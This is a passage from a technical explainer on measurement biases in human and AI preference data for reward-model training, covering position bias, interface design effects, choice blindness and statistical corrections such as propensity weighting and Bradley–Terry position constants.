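7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

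The second test needs more votes, about 19,600 in all, because the effect is smaller and both groups' win rates are uncertain.

| Size of effect | Votes to detect a lean to one side | Votes per group to compare two designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 4,300 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 200 | 380 |

About 15 votes would be enough to detect an imbalance as large as the 86% in Copilot Arena. The 5.1-point gap in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which is about 2.5 points from an even split when ties are excluded, would take about 3,000 votes to detect.

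These figures assume that votes are independent, but votes from the same person tend to resemble each other. When each user sees only one version, the team should multiply the required number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between one person's votes. With ten votes per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so 9,800 votes per group becomes about 14,200. A team that tests many elements also needs a stricter significance threshold, since testing 20 changes that have no effect at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

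### Repeating pairs with the order reversed

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI judges, repeated 10% of its pairs with the options swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, which suggests little position bias in that task.

When people choose a different answer after the order is reversed, the order may not be the reason, because people also change their minds when the screen stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only 68% of repeated judgements favoured the same answer after three days. A team should therefore also repeat some pairs in the original order. If people make the same choice 68% of the time in the original order and 60% in the reversed order, the order accounts for the eight-point gap.

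The direction of the switches provides a second check. Someone who switches answers on a reversed pair has chosen the same side of the screen twice. Suppose 400 of 1,000 reversed repeats produce a switch, 230 with the left chosen both times and 170 with the right. Random switches would give about 200 of each, with a standard deviation of 10, so 230 is good evidence that people favour the left. If some people habitually favour the left and others the right, these counts will balance, but the eight-point gap will remain.

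Teams can also repeat an item in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version, but the second version referred to maximising power output, so a reader could have seen it as less malicious.

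Consistency checks miss people who misunderstand the question in the same way every time. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if the company meant "useful to this person". Asking a few annotators what they think the question means is a better test of this.

### Showing two identical answers

Some items give people no basis for a judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Researchers can use pairs of identical answers to measure how often people report a preference when they have no basis for one.

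Food researchers have long used identical pairs to test for false preferences. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues served people pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies, some of them meant to be identical. Most people reported a preference between identical samples, even though they could answer "no preference" when comparing the two directly. They showed slightly fewer false preferences when they rated how much they liked each sample than when they were asked which they preferred. False preferences may be less common with chatbot answers, because readers can compare two texts word for word.

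Suppose people see 1,000 pairs in which both answers are identical and pick a winner in 600, choosing the left answer 360 times and the right 240 times. The content can't explain why the left won 60% of those choices. If people pick a winner in 70% of pairs whose answers differ, that is only ten percentage points more often than when the answers are identical, so the fact that people often pick a winner is weak evidence that they see a difference.

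The 60% baseline is an estimate. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that an earlier test for comparing real pairs with such a baseline gives too many false alarms unless the baseline comes from a very large sample. The paper compared five other tests and found two that work well with ordinary sample sizes. The baseline can also vary between kinds of product, so a company should measure it separately for chat and code.

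Comparing identical answers wastes live users' time, so a company should show such pairs rarely or keep them for paid annotators. Copilot Arena showed matching completions only once, which spared programmers a pointless choice but meant its log had no identical pairs for measuring how much the top position influences choices.

### The same tweets on five screens

A difference in labels matters most if it changes the model trained on them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, compared both. They recruited 917 people in the United States to decide whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs. Each design covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet:

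| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

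The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also needs the fewest clicks, and the researchers suspect it is the most common design in practice. People may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Or seeing the two labels together may have made them think harder about the difference. Hate speech always came first in the list, so its position could have mattered too. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth design with the labels reversed.

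They then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, on the labels from each design and compared the predictions on 750 other tweets. For offensive language, the four models trained on labels from the two-screen designs agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). The single-screen model agreed with them less, at 0.68 to 0.75. Each design's labels came from a different group of people, so ordinary differences between annotators are unlikely to explain why only the single-screen model differed from the rest. For hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and no design was clearly different from the others, so those differences may be noise.

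Accuracy alone would have made the problem look minor. Against labels from all five designs, the single-screen model had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on tweets with and without the label.)

No design was clearly best, so Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several. This prevents one design from shaping all the data, but averaging labels from several biased designs can still produce a biased result.

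Scoring reward models on an outside test can help a team choose between interface designs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three set-ups this way. When annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and notes on the task raised it by 1.1, and adding search engines and advanced language models raised it by 3.2. Models trained on the three subsets of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before the comparison, so only the last gain clearly stands out. Some of that gain may come from annotators adopting the language models' opinions.

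### Changing how people decide

The five screens for labelling tweets all used the same definitions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to change the rule people used to choose. Their participants compared two short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid map. The vehicle lost points for moving and gained them for collecting coins and reaching its destination.

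People can sensibly compare such paths by the points earned or by how close the decisions came to the best possible play. Winning a lottery is better than losing one under the first rule, but under the second, buying the ticket was a mistake either way. A training algorithm relies on an assumption about which rule people follow, and it may learn the wrong goals if that assumption is wrong.

The researchers ran three main experiments. In the first, they showed each path's points or decision quality beside it, without telling people to use the numbers. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two measures. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up to the second experiment trained people in one game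 and tested them in another.

| What changed | People per group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside the paths | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training in a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small | Slight, not statistically significant |

The first method is useful only as a demonstration, because a company that could display the true scores wouldn't need people's preferences. Training worked but was tiring, and the researchers blame fatigue for decision quality not carrying over to a new game.

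Rewording the question is the easiest method, but its effects are the hardest to predict. In another follow-up, which added random events to the game, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The wording didn't significantly shift choices towards considering both, but it did shift them towards the quality of the decisions. Teams therefore need to test a new question even when its meaning seems obvious.

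A shift in people's choices did not always lead to better training. People trained to count points did so, but the algorithm learned the game's goals less well from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the goals being hard to work out from points alone. In the follow-up with a different game, training people to judge decisions did not measurably change their choices, but the algorithm still learned better from those choices.

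These experiments were small and used a simple game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most chatbot training compares single answers, for which the two rules largely coincide. The findings should matter more for agents that take many steps, whose good plans can still turn out badly.

### When steering hides disagreement

Guiding annotators towards one rule improves the data when they disagree only about what the question means. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, a clearer question will remove a disagreement that had nothing to do with their tastes. In the grid game, the researchers also taught everyone the same scoring system, so they could check whether the algorithm had learned the right goals.

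Steering does harm when people agree on what the question means but want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a concise answer and 40 prefer a detailed one. The company then tells them to favour concise answers, and 95 choose the concise one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0.41 to 2.94, although nobody's taste has changed. Annotators agree more often and the reward model predicts their votes more accurately, but the data now record 35 of the 40 people who wanted detail as preferring the concise answer.

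A better fit between the data and the model therefore doesn't show that the data is better. The company needs a check that the instructions didn't influence, such as expert reviews or the choices of users who never saw the instructions. It can also ask a control group a neutral question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different rules, since each can contain information that the others lack.

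Removing inconsistent annotators can have a similar effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in the harm dataset, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the annotators had rated requests as about 13 points less harmful than the other half had, so the filtering also removed many lenient annotators. This link may be partly due to the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

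### Asking people to explain their choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether written explanations can confirm that annotators meant what they clicked, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Participants failed to notice the swap 87% of the time.

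Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page displayed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page displayed the answer the person had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or the letter of the one displayed.

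Of the 200 swaps, people reported only 18, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned (with a 95% interval of 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people reported none of their four. The explanations for undetected swaps were no different in length or timing from genuine ones. AI raters sorted all 200 by content, and Wu reports checking the classifications by hand:

| What the explanation did | Number | Share |
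|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected answer now on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

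An explanation therefore doesn't verify a label. If a software error had recorded the wrong answer and shown it to these people, most would have given a reason for it or said something that fitted either answer. But the experiment doesn't show that their original clicks were meaningless, because the swap came after the choice and more than a third of the explanations still matched the answer they had picked.

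Nine participants reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore an upper estimate of how often people were unaware, though an annotation company would receive no report whether people missed a swap or noticed it and said nothing.

The deception limits how far the result applies to ordinary products, which don't normally replace a person's choice. Many annotation tools also keep both answers visible, which should make a swap easier to spot. With only 50 people, the study was too small to compare different kinds of annotators. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose, or to say how confident they are, but didn't test either.

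AI judges weren't a dependable substitute for human ones. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the opposite answer. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

### Why reward-model accuracy can look healthy

Another common check is to train a reward model and see how often it predicts the preferred answer in pairs it hasn't seen. Wu tested this by randomly reversing some of the labels in 160,800 training pairs and leaving the test pairs alone. One reward model had 86 million parameters and the other two billion. For the smaller one, accuracy fell as follows:

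| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

With half the labels reversed, the training data contain no information about which answer people preferred. Few teams would notice the 0.9-point fall that comes from reversing 10%. But Wu treats the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers as the strength of the reward signal, and that gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

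Random labelling errors can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing a model's accuracy. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 10% of labels are reversed at random, A's share becomes 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, or 74%. A is still the favourite, so a model that learns this share perfectly makes the same prediction and has the same accuracy. But the Bradley–Terry gap between the scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05, and it falls to half its original size when about 22% of labels are reversed.

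A smaller gap can be harmless. If every gap shrank by half, the model would still rank all the answers in the same order. But with 10% of labels reversed, Wu's smaller model changed which answer it ranked higher in about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely moved because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the winners with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared when half were. Even then, the damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a team watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. That model also tended to give longer answers higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.39).

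Random reversals only imperfectly imitate interface bias, which is most likely to change a decision when two answers are close. Errors on close pairs also do more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, the signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. The figures also come from small reward models and one old dataset, in which Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of labels were already wrong. Errors affected the larger model less, and they may affect commercial reward models less still.

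Interface bias pushes many labels in the same direction, and a company's test labels usually come from the same screen as its training labels. If that screen leads raters to prefer long answers, a reward model that has learned this preference will predict the test labels well, and its measured accuracy may even rise. A team can detect the bias by training a separate reward model on the votes from each version of the screen and scoring the same new pairs of answers with both. It can then send the pairs on which the two models disagree to experts.

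## Correcting data that has already been collected

Experiments improve the data a company has yet to collect. With a log that already exists, an analyst can count some records more heavily than others, add terms to a regression or collect a small extra sample for comparison. Each remedy suits a particular bias and relies on an assumption that the log alone usually can't confirm:

| Bias | Remedy | What the remedy assumes |
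|---|---|---|
| Some topics or users get more ratings | Weight by topic or user group | Within each group, rated and unrated answers are equally good |
| Users rate bad answers more often | Take weights from a random sample of requested ratings | Nearly everyone in the sample replies |
| The top answer gets extra votes | Add a position constant to the Bradley–Terry model | Voters compare both answers, and the log records the order |
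| Longer answers win more votes | Style control | The extra length has no merit of its own |
| Wording causes a known share of wrong clicks | Adjust for the error rate | The rate from an experiment applies to the whole log |

### Counting rare ratings more heavily

Inverse propensity weighting weights each rating by one divided by the probability that it was recorded. If users rate 1% of a certain kind of answer, each of those ratings stands for 100 answers.

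In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, users rated 1% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones, which produced 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down. The weights are 1/0.01 = 100 for a thumbs-up and 1/0.04 = 25 for a thumbs-down, so the corrected approval rate is:

(80 × 100) / (80 × 100 + 80 × 25) = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

This is the true share of good answers. With only 160 ratings, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, even if the weights are exactly right.

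Now suppose the analyst wrongly believes that users rate 2% of bad answers. Halving the assumed propensity doubles the weight for a thumbs-down to 50, which doubles the apparent number of bad answers and lowers the estimate to 8,000 / 12,000, or 67%.

This mistake is detectable because the weights should add up to roughly 10,000, the number of answers shown, and here they add up to 12,000. But any two weights that sum to 125 pass this check, including those that give approval rates of 50% and 20%, which are also consistent with the log. The weights can therefore be estimated from the log when the propensity depends only on something recorded there, such as the topic, but not when data are missing not at random.

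### Evidence from search results and song ratings

Search engines were an early test of these weights because users often miss good results far down the page. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, measured this effect on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped its top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21. The researchers compared how often users clicked the original top result at each position. At the least visible positions, users were about 12% as likely to look at a result as they were at the top, so a click there counted about eight times as much as a click at the top.

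The researchers trained one ranking program on 21 days of weighted clicks and another on the same clicks without weights. In a live test that mixed both programs' results on one page, the weighted program won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties. The researchers needed the swaps only for the short experiment, and the training clicks came from ordinary searches.

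In simulations, more clicks kept improving the weighted program but hardly helped the unweighted one. The unweighted program did better when there were few clicks, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks could dominate the weighted program. Analysts can limit this by capping the weights, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. The simulations also suggest choosing lower weights when in doubt, because weights that were too small for rarely seen results still worked better than no weights, while weights that were too large could do harm.

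The method requires that every relevant result have some chance of being seen, and that this chance depend only on things the analyst can observe. The second requirement isn't met when people choose what to rate based on how much they like it.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows how such choices can mislead. In a simulation based on film ratings, one-star ratings were 64 times less likely to be logged than four- or five-star ratings. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to some four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. When calculated from the raw log, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Weighting the logged ratings recovered both true figures.

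In the simulation, the researchers knew the weights. For real ratings, they estimated them with this formula:

propensity of a rating = (its share of the log × overall response rate) / its true share

The formula gives 0.50 × 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.01 for the thumbs-up in the 10,000-answer log and 0.50 × 0.016 / 0.20 = 0.04 for the thumbs-down. The log contains everything in the formula except the true share, which has to come from a random sample.

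Schnabel and colleagues had such a sample for the Yahoo song ratings described earlier. For a second dataset, they asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. There they estimated the weights from characteristics such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. They trained a rating predictor on the self-selected ratings and tested it on the random ones:

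| Data | Source of the weights | Mean squared error without weights | Mean squared error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | A small random sample of ratings | 1.89 | 0.99 |
| Coats | Characteristics of shoppers and coats | 1.20 | 1.09 |

Weighting nearly halved the error for songs and cut it by 9% for coats. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap between these results to the random sample. Still, the song result is good evidence that a few random ratings can make a large biased log much more useful. The sources on chatbot thumbs ratings include no comparable published test, and response rates for thumbs are also far lower.

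### What 400 requested ratings add

Suppose a company picks 400 of the 10,000 answers at random, asks the users who received them for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and gets a reply about every one. If true approval is 80%, the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two points

The estimate will usually fall between 76% and 84%, and it needs no weights. If the company only wants to know overall approval, it can ignore the voluntary ratings.

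The voluntary ratings are still useful for tasks that need more data, such as training a reward model, and the sample of requested ratings can be used to estimate their bias. If the sample has four good answers for every bad one, while the log of voluntary ratings has equal numbers, users must volunteer ratings for bad answers about four times as often as for good ones. With 400 requested ratings and 160 voluntary ones, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 2.7 to 5.9. A much larger log would narrow the interval to about 3.1 to 5.1, and the company would need a larger sample to narrow it further.

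A company can use a small random sample to correct a much larger log of ratings. Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of Yahoo's random ratings, about 2,700, to weight more than 300,000 voluntary ones. But a company that applies the same ratio everywhere assumes that users behave alike across topics, models and versions of the screen. To compare these groups, it should sample from each of them, and it should take a new sample after changing the buttons.

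Without random data, analysts have to rely on assumptions. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) divides the methods used for recommender systems into those that use random data and those that don't. The second group includes some that model how a specific bias arises.

### When people in the sample don't reply

Few companies will get 400 replies from 400 requests. Of those 400 users, 320 liked their answer and 80 didn't. If half of the satisfied users and 80% of the dissatisfied ones reply, the company receives 160 thumbs-up and 64 thumbs-down, so approval appears to be 71% instead of 80%. The nonresponse formula applies here as it did to the log, but the bias is about nine points instead of 30 because the two response rates are closer.

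The high response rate also limits the possible error. Approval would be 40% if all 176 users who didn't respond disliked their answers, and 84% if they all liked them. For the voluntary log, the same calculation gives a range from about 1% to 99%.

The company can narrow the range by following up with some silent users. Suppose it picks a quarter of the silent users at random and persuades all 44 to reply, perhaps by paying them. On average, 40 will be satisfied and four dissatisfied. Each reply represents four silent users, so the totals become 160 + 160 = 320 thumbs-up and 64 + 16 = 80 thumbs-down, which is 80% approval. If some of the 44 still refuse, part of the bias remains. Payment might also make people more generous, which would be a framing bias.

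### Matching the raters to the users

Demographic reweighting adjusts the weight of ratings so that each group of users counts in proportion to its real size. If new users make up half of a chatbot's audience but provide only 20% of the ratings, the analyst gives their ratings half the total weight.

Reweighting ratings by user group works if the users in each group who rate have the same opinions as those who don't, for example among new users. It doesn't correct for users within a group rating bad answers more often than good ones, and it can make the overall figure less accurate if that bias had partly cancelled out the imbalance between groups.

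Outsiders often lack the information they need to correct the data. The Arena votes used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) are labeled with a time, a language and a type of task, but nothing identifies the voter, and one person may have voted many times. An analyst can therefore rebalance the votes by language but not by age or occupation.

The paper does weight votes in another way. It divides each vote by the share of all votes that compared the same two models, so that the most common pairings do not dominate the results. This correction is safer than one for voters' behaviour because the frequency of each pairing can be counted from the data.

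### Modelling the silence

Economists have another way to correct for nonresponse that depends on opinion, the Heckman-type selection model, named after James Heckman. It has one equation for whether people respond and another for what they think, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. To estimate that correlation credibly, the analyst needs something that changes whether people respond without changing their opinions, such as a small reward offered to randomly chosen users.

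Suppose the reward raises the response rate from 1% to 5% for good answers and from 4% to 8% for bad ones. If everyone received the offer, the log of 10,000 answers would contain 400 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, and approval would rise from 50% to 71%. The people who responded only because of the reward were therefore more satisfied than those who would have responded without it. The model extends this pattern to everyone who didn't respond. But it extrapolates from a response rate of 5.6% to 100%, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, usually a bell curve.

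The wrong kind of nudge can lead to a confident but wrong estimate. The brighter button in the earlier example would double both kinds of rating and leave measured approval at 50%. A Heckman-type model would then show no link between responding and opinion, and would wrongly estimate true approval at 50%. The button changes whether people respond without changing their opinions, as the model requires. The error arises because the model assumes a gradual willingness to respond, and noticing a button doesn't work that way.

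Schnabel and colleagues report mixed results for related models, which jointly estimate people's ratings and which items they choose to rate. One had a mean squared error of 2.18 on the Yahoo songs, worse than the 1.89 from ignoring selection. Another had a published error of 1.12, not far from the 0.99 that weighting achieved, and did slightly better than weighting on a different measure. A company that uses such a model should report how much its results change under other assumptions.

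### Two chances to be right

Doubly robust estimates combine weighting with prediction. The analyst first predicts the opinion of every answer's reader, including those who gave no rating. The analyst then uses the rated answers to correct the predictions, dividing each error by the answer's propensity:

estimate = average prediction + (sum of (actual − predicted) / propensity) / number of answers

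Apart from random error, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives 5,000 answers about code and 5,000 about cooking. Users like 60% of the code answers and rate 4%, giving 120 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down. They like 90% of the cooking answers and rate 1%, giving 45 thumbs-up and five thumbs-down. True approval across all 10,000 answers is 75%.

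| Predictions | Propensities | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (50% for everything) | Right (4% and 1%) | 75% |
| Right (60% and 90%) | Wrong (2.5% for everything) | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 66% |

In the first row, the code and cooking ratings each contain 20 more thumbs-up than predicted. The correction is (20/0.04 + 20/0.01) / 10,000 = 0.25, which raises the prediction from 50% to 75%. In the second row, the predictions are right on average, so their errors cancel out and the wrong propensities don't bias the estimate.

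When users' opinions affect whether they leave a rating, the predictions and the weights tend to be wrong together. An analyst who learns the predictions from 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down will predict 50% approval, and if they know only the overall response rate, they will weight every rating equally. The estimate stays at 50%, so the analyst still needs a random sample.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "doubly robust" in a different sense. Its method protects training against two other mistakes: a wrong model of people's preferences and a wrong estimate of how likely the original chatbot was to write each answer. In a test with artificial preferences about film reviews, the method's estimate was accurate when either the preference model or the likelihood estimate was right, and much less accurate when both were wrong. On Anthropic's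 public dialogue data, an AI judge preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained by a standard RLHF method 57% of the time. The method assumes that every pair has a vote, so it does not protect against missing ratings.

### Training reward models on copies and likes

Some logs contain only positive signals. A chatbot's log might show that a user copied an answer, but it never shows that a user chose not to copy one because it was bad. People may also often copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it.

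*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a copy as the effect of two causes, both of which are required. The user must like the answer and be inclined to act on it. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains a predictor for each and uses both to interpret uncopied answers. Suppose the predictors give a 60% chance that the user liked an answer and a 50% chance that this user would copy an answer they liked. The chance of no copy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the chance that the user liked the answer but didn't copy it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. Training therefore treats the uncopied answer as 0.3/0.7, or 43%, liked instead of counting it as a failure.

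The researchers tested this on three public datasets in which answers already had ratings. They hid some of the positive ratings, with a probability that depended on the true preference, and treated everything else as unlabelled. They then measured how much of the variation in the true preferences each reward model could explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
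|---|---|---|---|
| Count every unlabelled answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections helped little, and sometimes gave worse results than no correction. Both need explicit dislikes, so the researchers had to count unlabelled answers as dislikes. Some of those labels were wrong, and weighting can't fix them. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when few satisfied users left a signal. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the uncorrected method was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers got a positive label and about 0.10 when 90% did.

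Better reward models also led to safer chatbots. The team used several of the reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and an AI judge scored the results for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests. The safety score was 0.84 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

These results are promising, but the researchers created the missing data themselves. In a real log, a copy rate of 4% could mean that users like 80% of answers and copy 5% of those, or that they like 40% and copy 10%. ImplicitRM has to use patterns across answers to distinguish these cases, and its mathematical guarantee holds only if its estimated probabilities are correct. It also assumes that every copy shows approval, although people sometimes copy a bad answer to complain about it. Asking users to rate a random sample of answers would test both assumptions. *CausalRM*,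 by an overlapping team (Wang, Pan and colleagues), also proposes training reward models on feedback from ordinary use instead of paid annotators' labels.

Confounding is a further problem, because the person who asks a question usually also judges the answer. If experts ask most of the technical questions and like short answers, a reward model may learn to prefer short answers to technical questions, which may serve beginners badly. Having randomly chosen people judge the answers removes this confounding, but they may understand the question less well than the person who asked it.

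### Adding a constant for position

To correct for position, an analyst can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B + c × position)))

Position is 1 when A is on top and −1 when A is below. The regression estimates c along with the scores, and the analyst ranks the models by their scores alone. The regression can also include the length and formatting terms used in style control, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies to votes from compar:IA.

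In Copilot Arena, programmers chose the top completion 86% of the time. If the completions were evenly matched, c, the advantage of being on top, would be the logarithm of 0.86/0.14, or about 1.8. A model with a true win rate of 70% has a lead of 0.85 in score. When its completion is on top, adding c raises the lead to about 2.66, and it should win 93% of the time. When its completion is below, subtracting c lowers the lead to about −0.97, and it should win 28% of the time.

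The constant assumes that everyone compares the completions and gives the top one a head start. If most voters instead never compare, the same model would win 92% of the time on top and 20% below. The table extends both explanations to a pair with a much larger difference in quality:

| A's true win rate | Everyone compares: A on top, A below | Most never compare: A on top, A below |
|---|---|---|
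| 50% | 86%, 14% | 86%, 14% |
| 70% | 93%, 28% | 92%, 20% |
| 95% | 99%, 76% | 99%, 27% |

Votes on one pair of models can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation has two unknowns and the pair provides only two win rates. If A wins 92% of votes when shown on top and 20% when shown below, the formula with a constant also fits perfectly, but it puts A's true win rate at 62% instead of 70%. An analyst who wrongly chose that formula would understate A's lead, and the fit would not reveal the mistake.

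A company could find out whether voters compare both completions by occasionally showing them a sound completion and one that is plainly broken. If everyone compares, the sound one should often win even when it is shown at the bottom. But if 72% of voters never look at the bottom completion, the sound one can win there at most 28% of the time.

Individual voting records offer another way to test whether some people always choose the top completion or everyone is equally biased toward it. Copilot Arena's users cast about seven votes each on average. If every vote had the same independent 86% chance of going to the top completion, about 35% of people with seven votes would choose the top one every time. If 72% of people always chose the top one and the rest compared carefully, the figure would be about 72%. This test won't work if the same person compares carefully only some of the time.

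Some choices may depend on quality and others on a feature such as position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model, factorBT, that allows for this mixture. Fitting both a mixture model and one with a constant, then checking which better predicts votes not used to fit either, would be more informative than assuming a constant from the start.

### Why random order still needs the constant

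Random order still leaves the differences between scores too small, as the earlier example of a 70% win rate showed. Liu and colleagues give an approximation for closely matched answers. If the analyst leaves position out of the regression, score differences shrink to about 1 − D² of their true size, where D is the top answer's share of votes minus the bottom answer's share when the two are equally good. For Copilot Arena, D would be 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, and 1 − 0.72² is 0.48, so the differences would be about half their true size.

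Liu and colleagues tested the formula on AI judges, and it closely predicted the shrinkage for 15 of them. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results didn't remove the shrinkage. On MT-Bench, adding the position term moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude v1, which matched human votes.

The same error can make a useful judge look unreliable. A judge with a strong preference for the first answer seems to respond weakly to quality, even if quality affects its choices as much as it affects any other judge's. On three of four datasets, correcting for position changed which three judges looked least sensitive to quality. Companies that score human annotators similarly should check for a preference for one position before removing anyone.

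The correction works only if the order in which models are shown varies enough. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for separating the effect of position from quality. Showing the same pair of models in both orders is enough. But if a company always puts its new models on the left and its old ones on the right, and never compares two new models or two old ones with each other, any advantage from being on the left looks exactly like an improvement in the new models.

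Filtering collected data can remove this variety. Mittal and colleagues kept only votes for the bottom completion, so nobody could estimate a position constant from their filtered data. A dataset that always lists the preferred answer first, without recording where it was on the screen, also can't be used to estimate one.

Cai and colleagues also combine a small number of human votes with many AI judgements. They remove each AI judge's position effect, then look for the ordering that the judges share and use the human votes to adjust it. Ranking 20 models from human votes alone requires estimating 19 differences. If people agree with the judges' shared ordering and relative spacing, and only the overall scale differs, the method needs human votes to estimate only that scale. If people's preferences differ in other ways, relying on the AI judges introduces an error that more human votes won't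 remove, so the method adjusts how much weight it gives the judges.

This could make a small sample of human votes more useful, but the method has no term for people's position bias. It treats the human votes as the standard, so a company would have to balance the order of the answers when collecting votes and correct the votes separately.

### Answers never shown, users never asked

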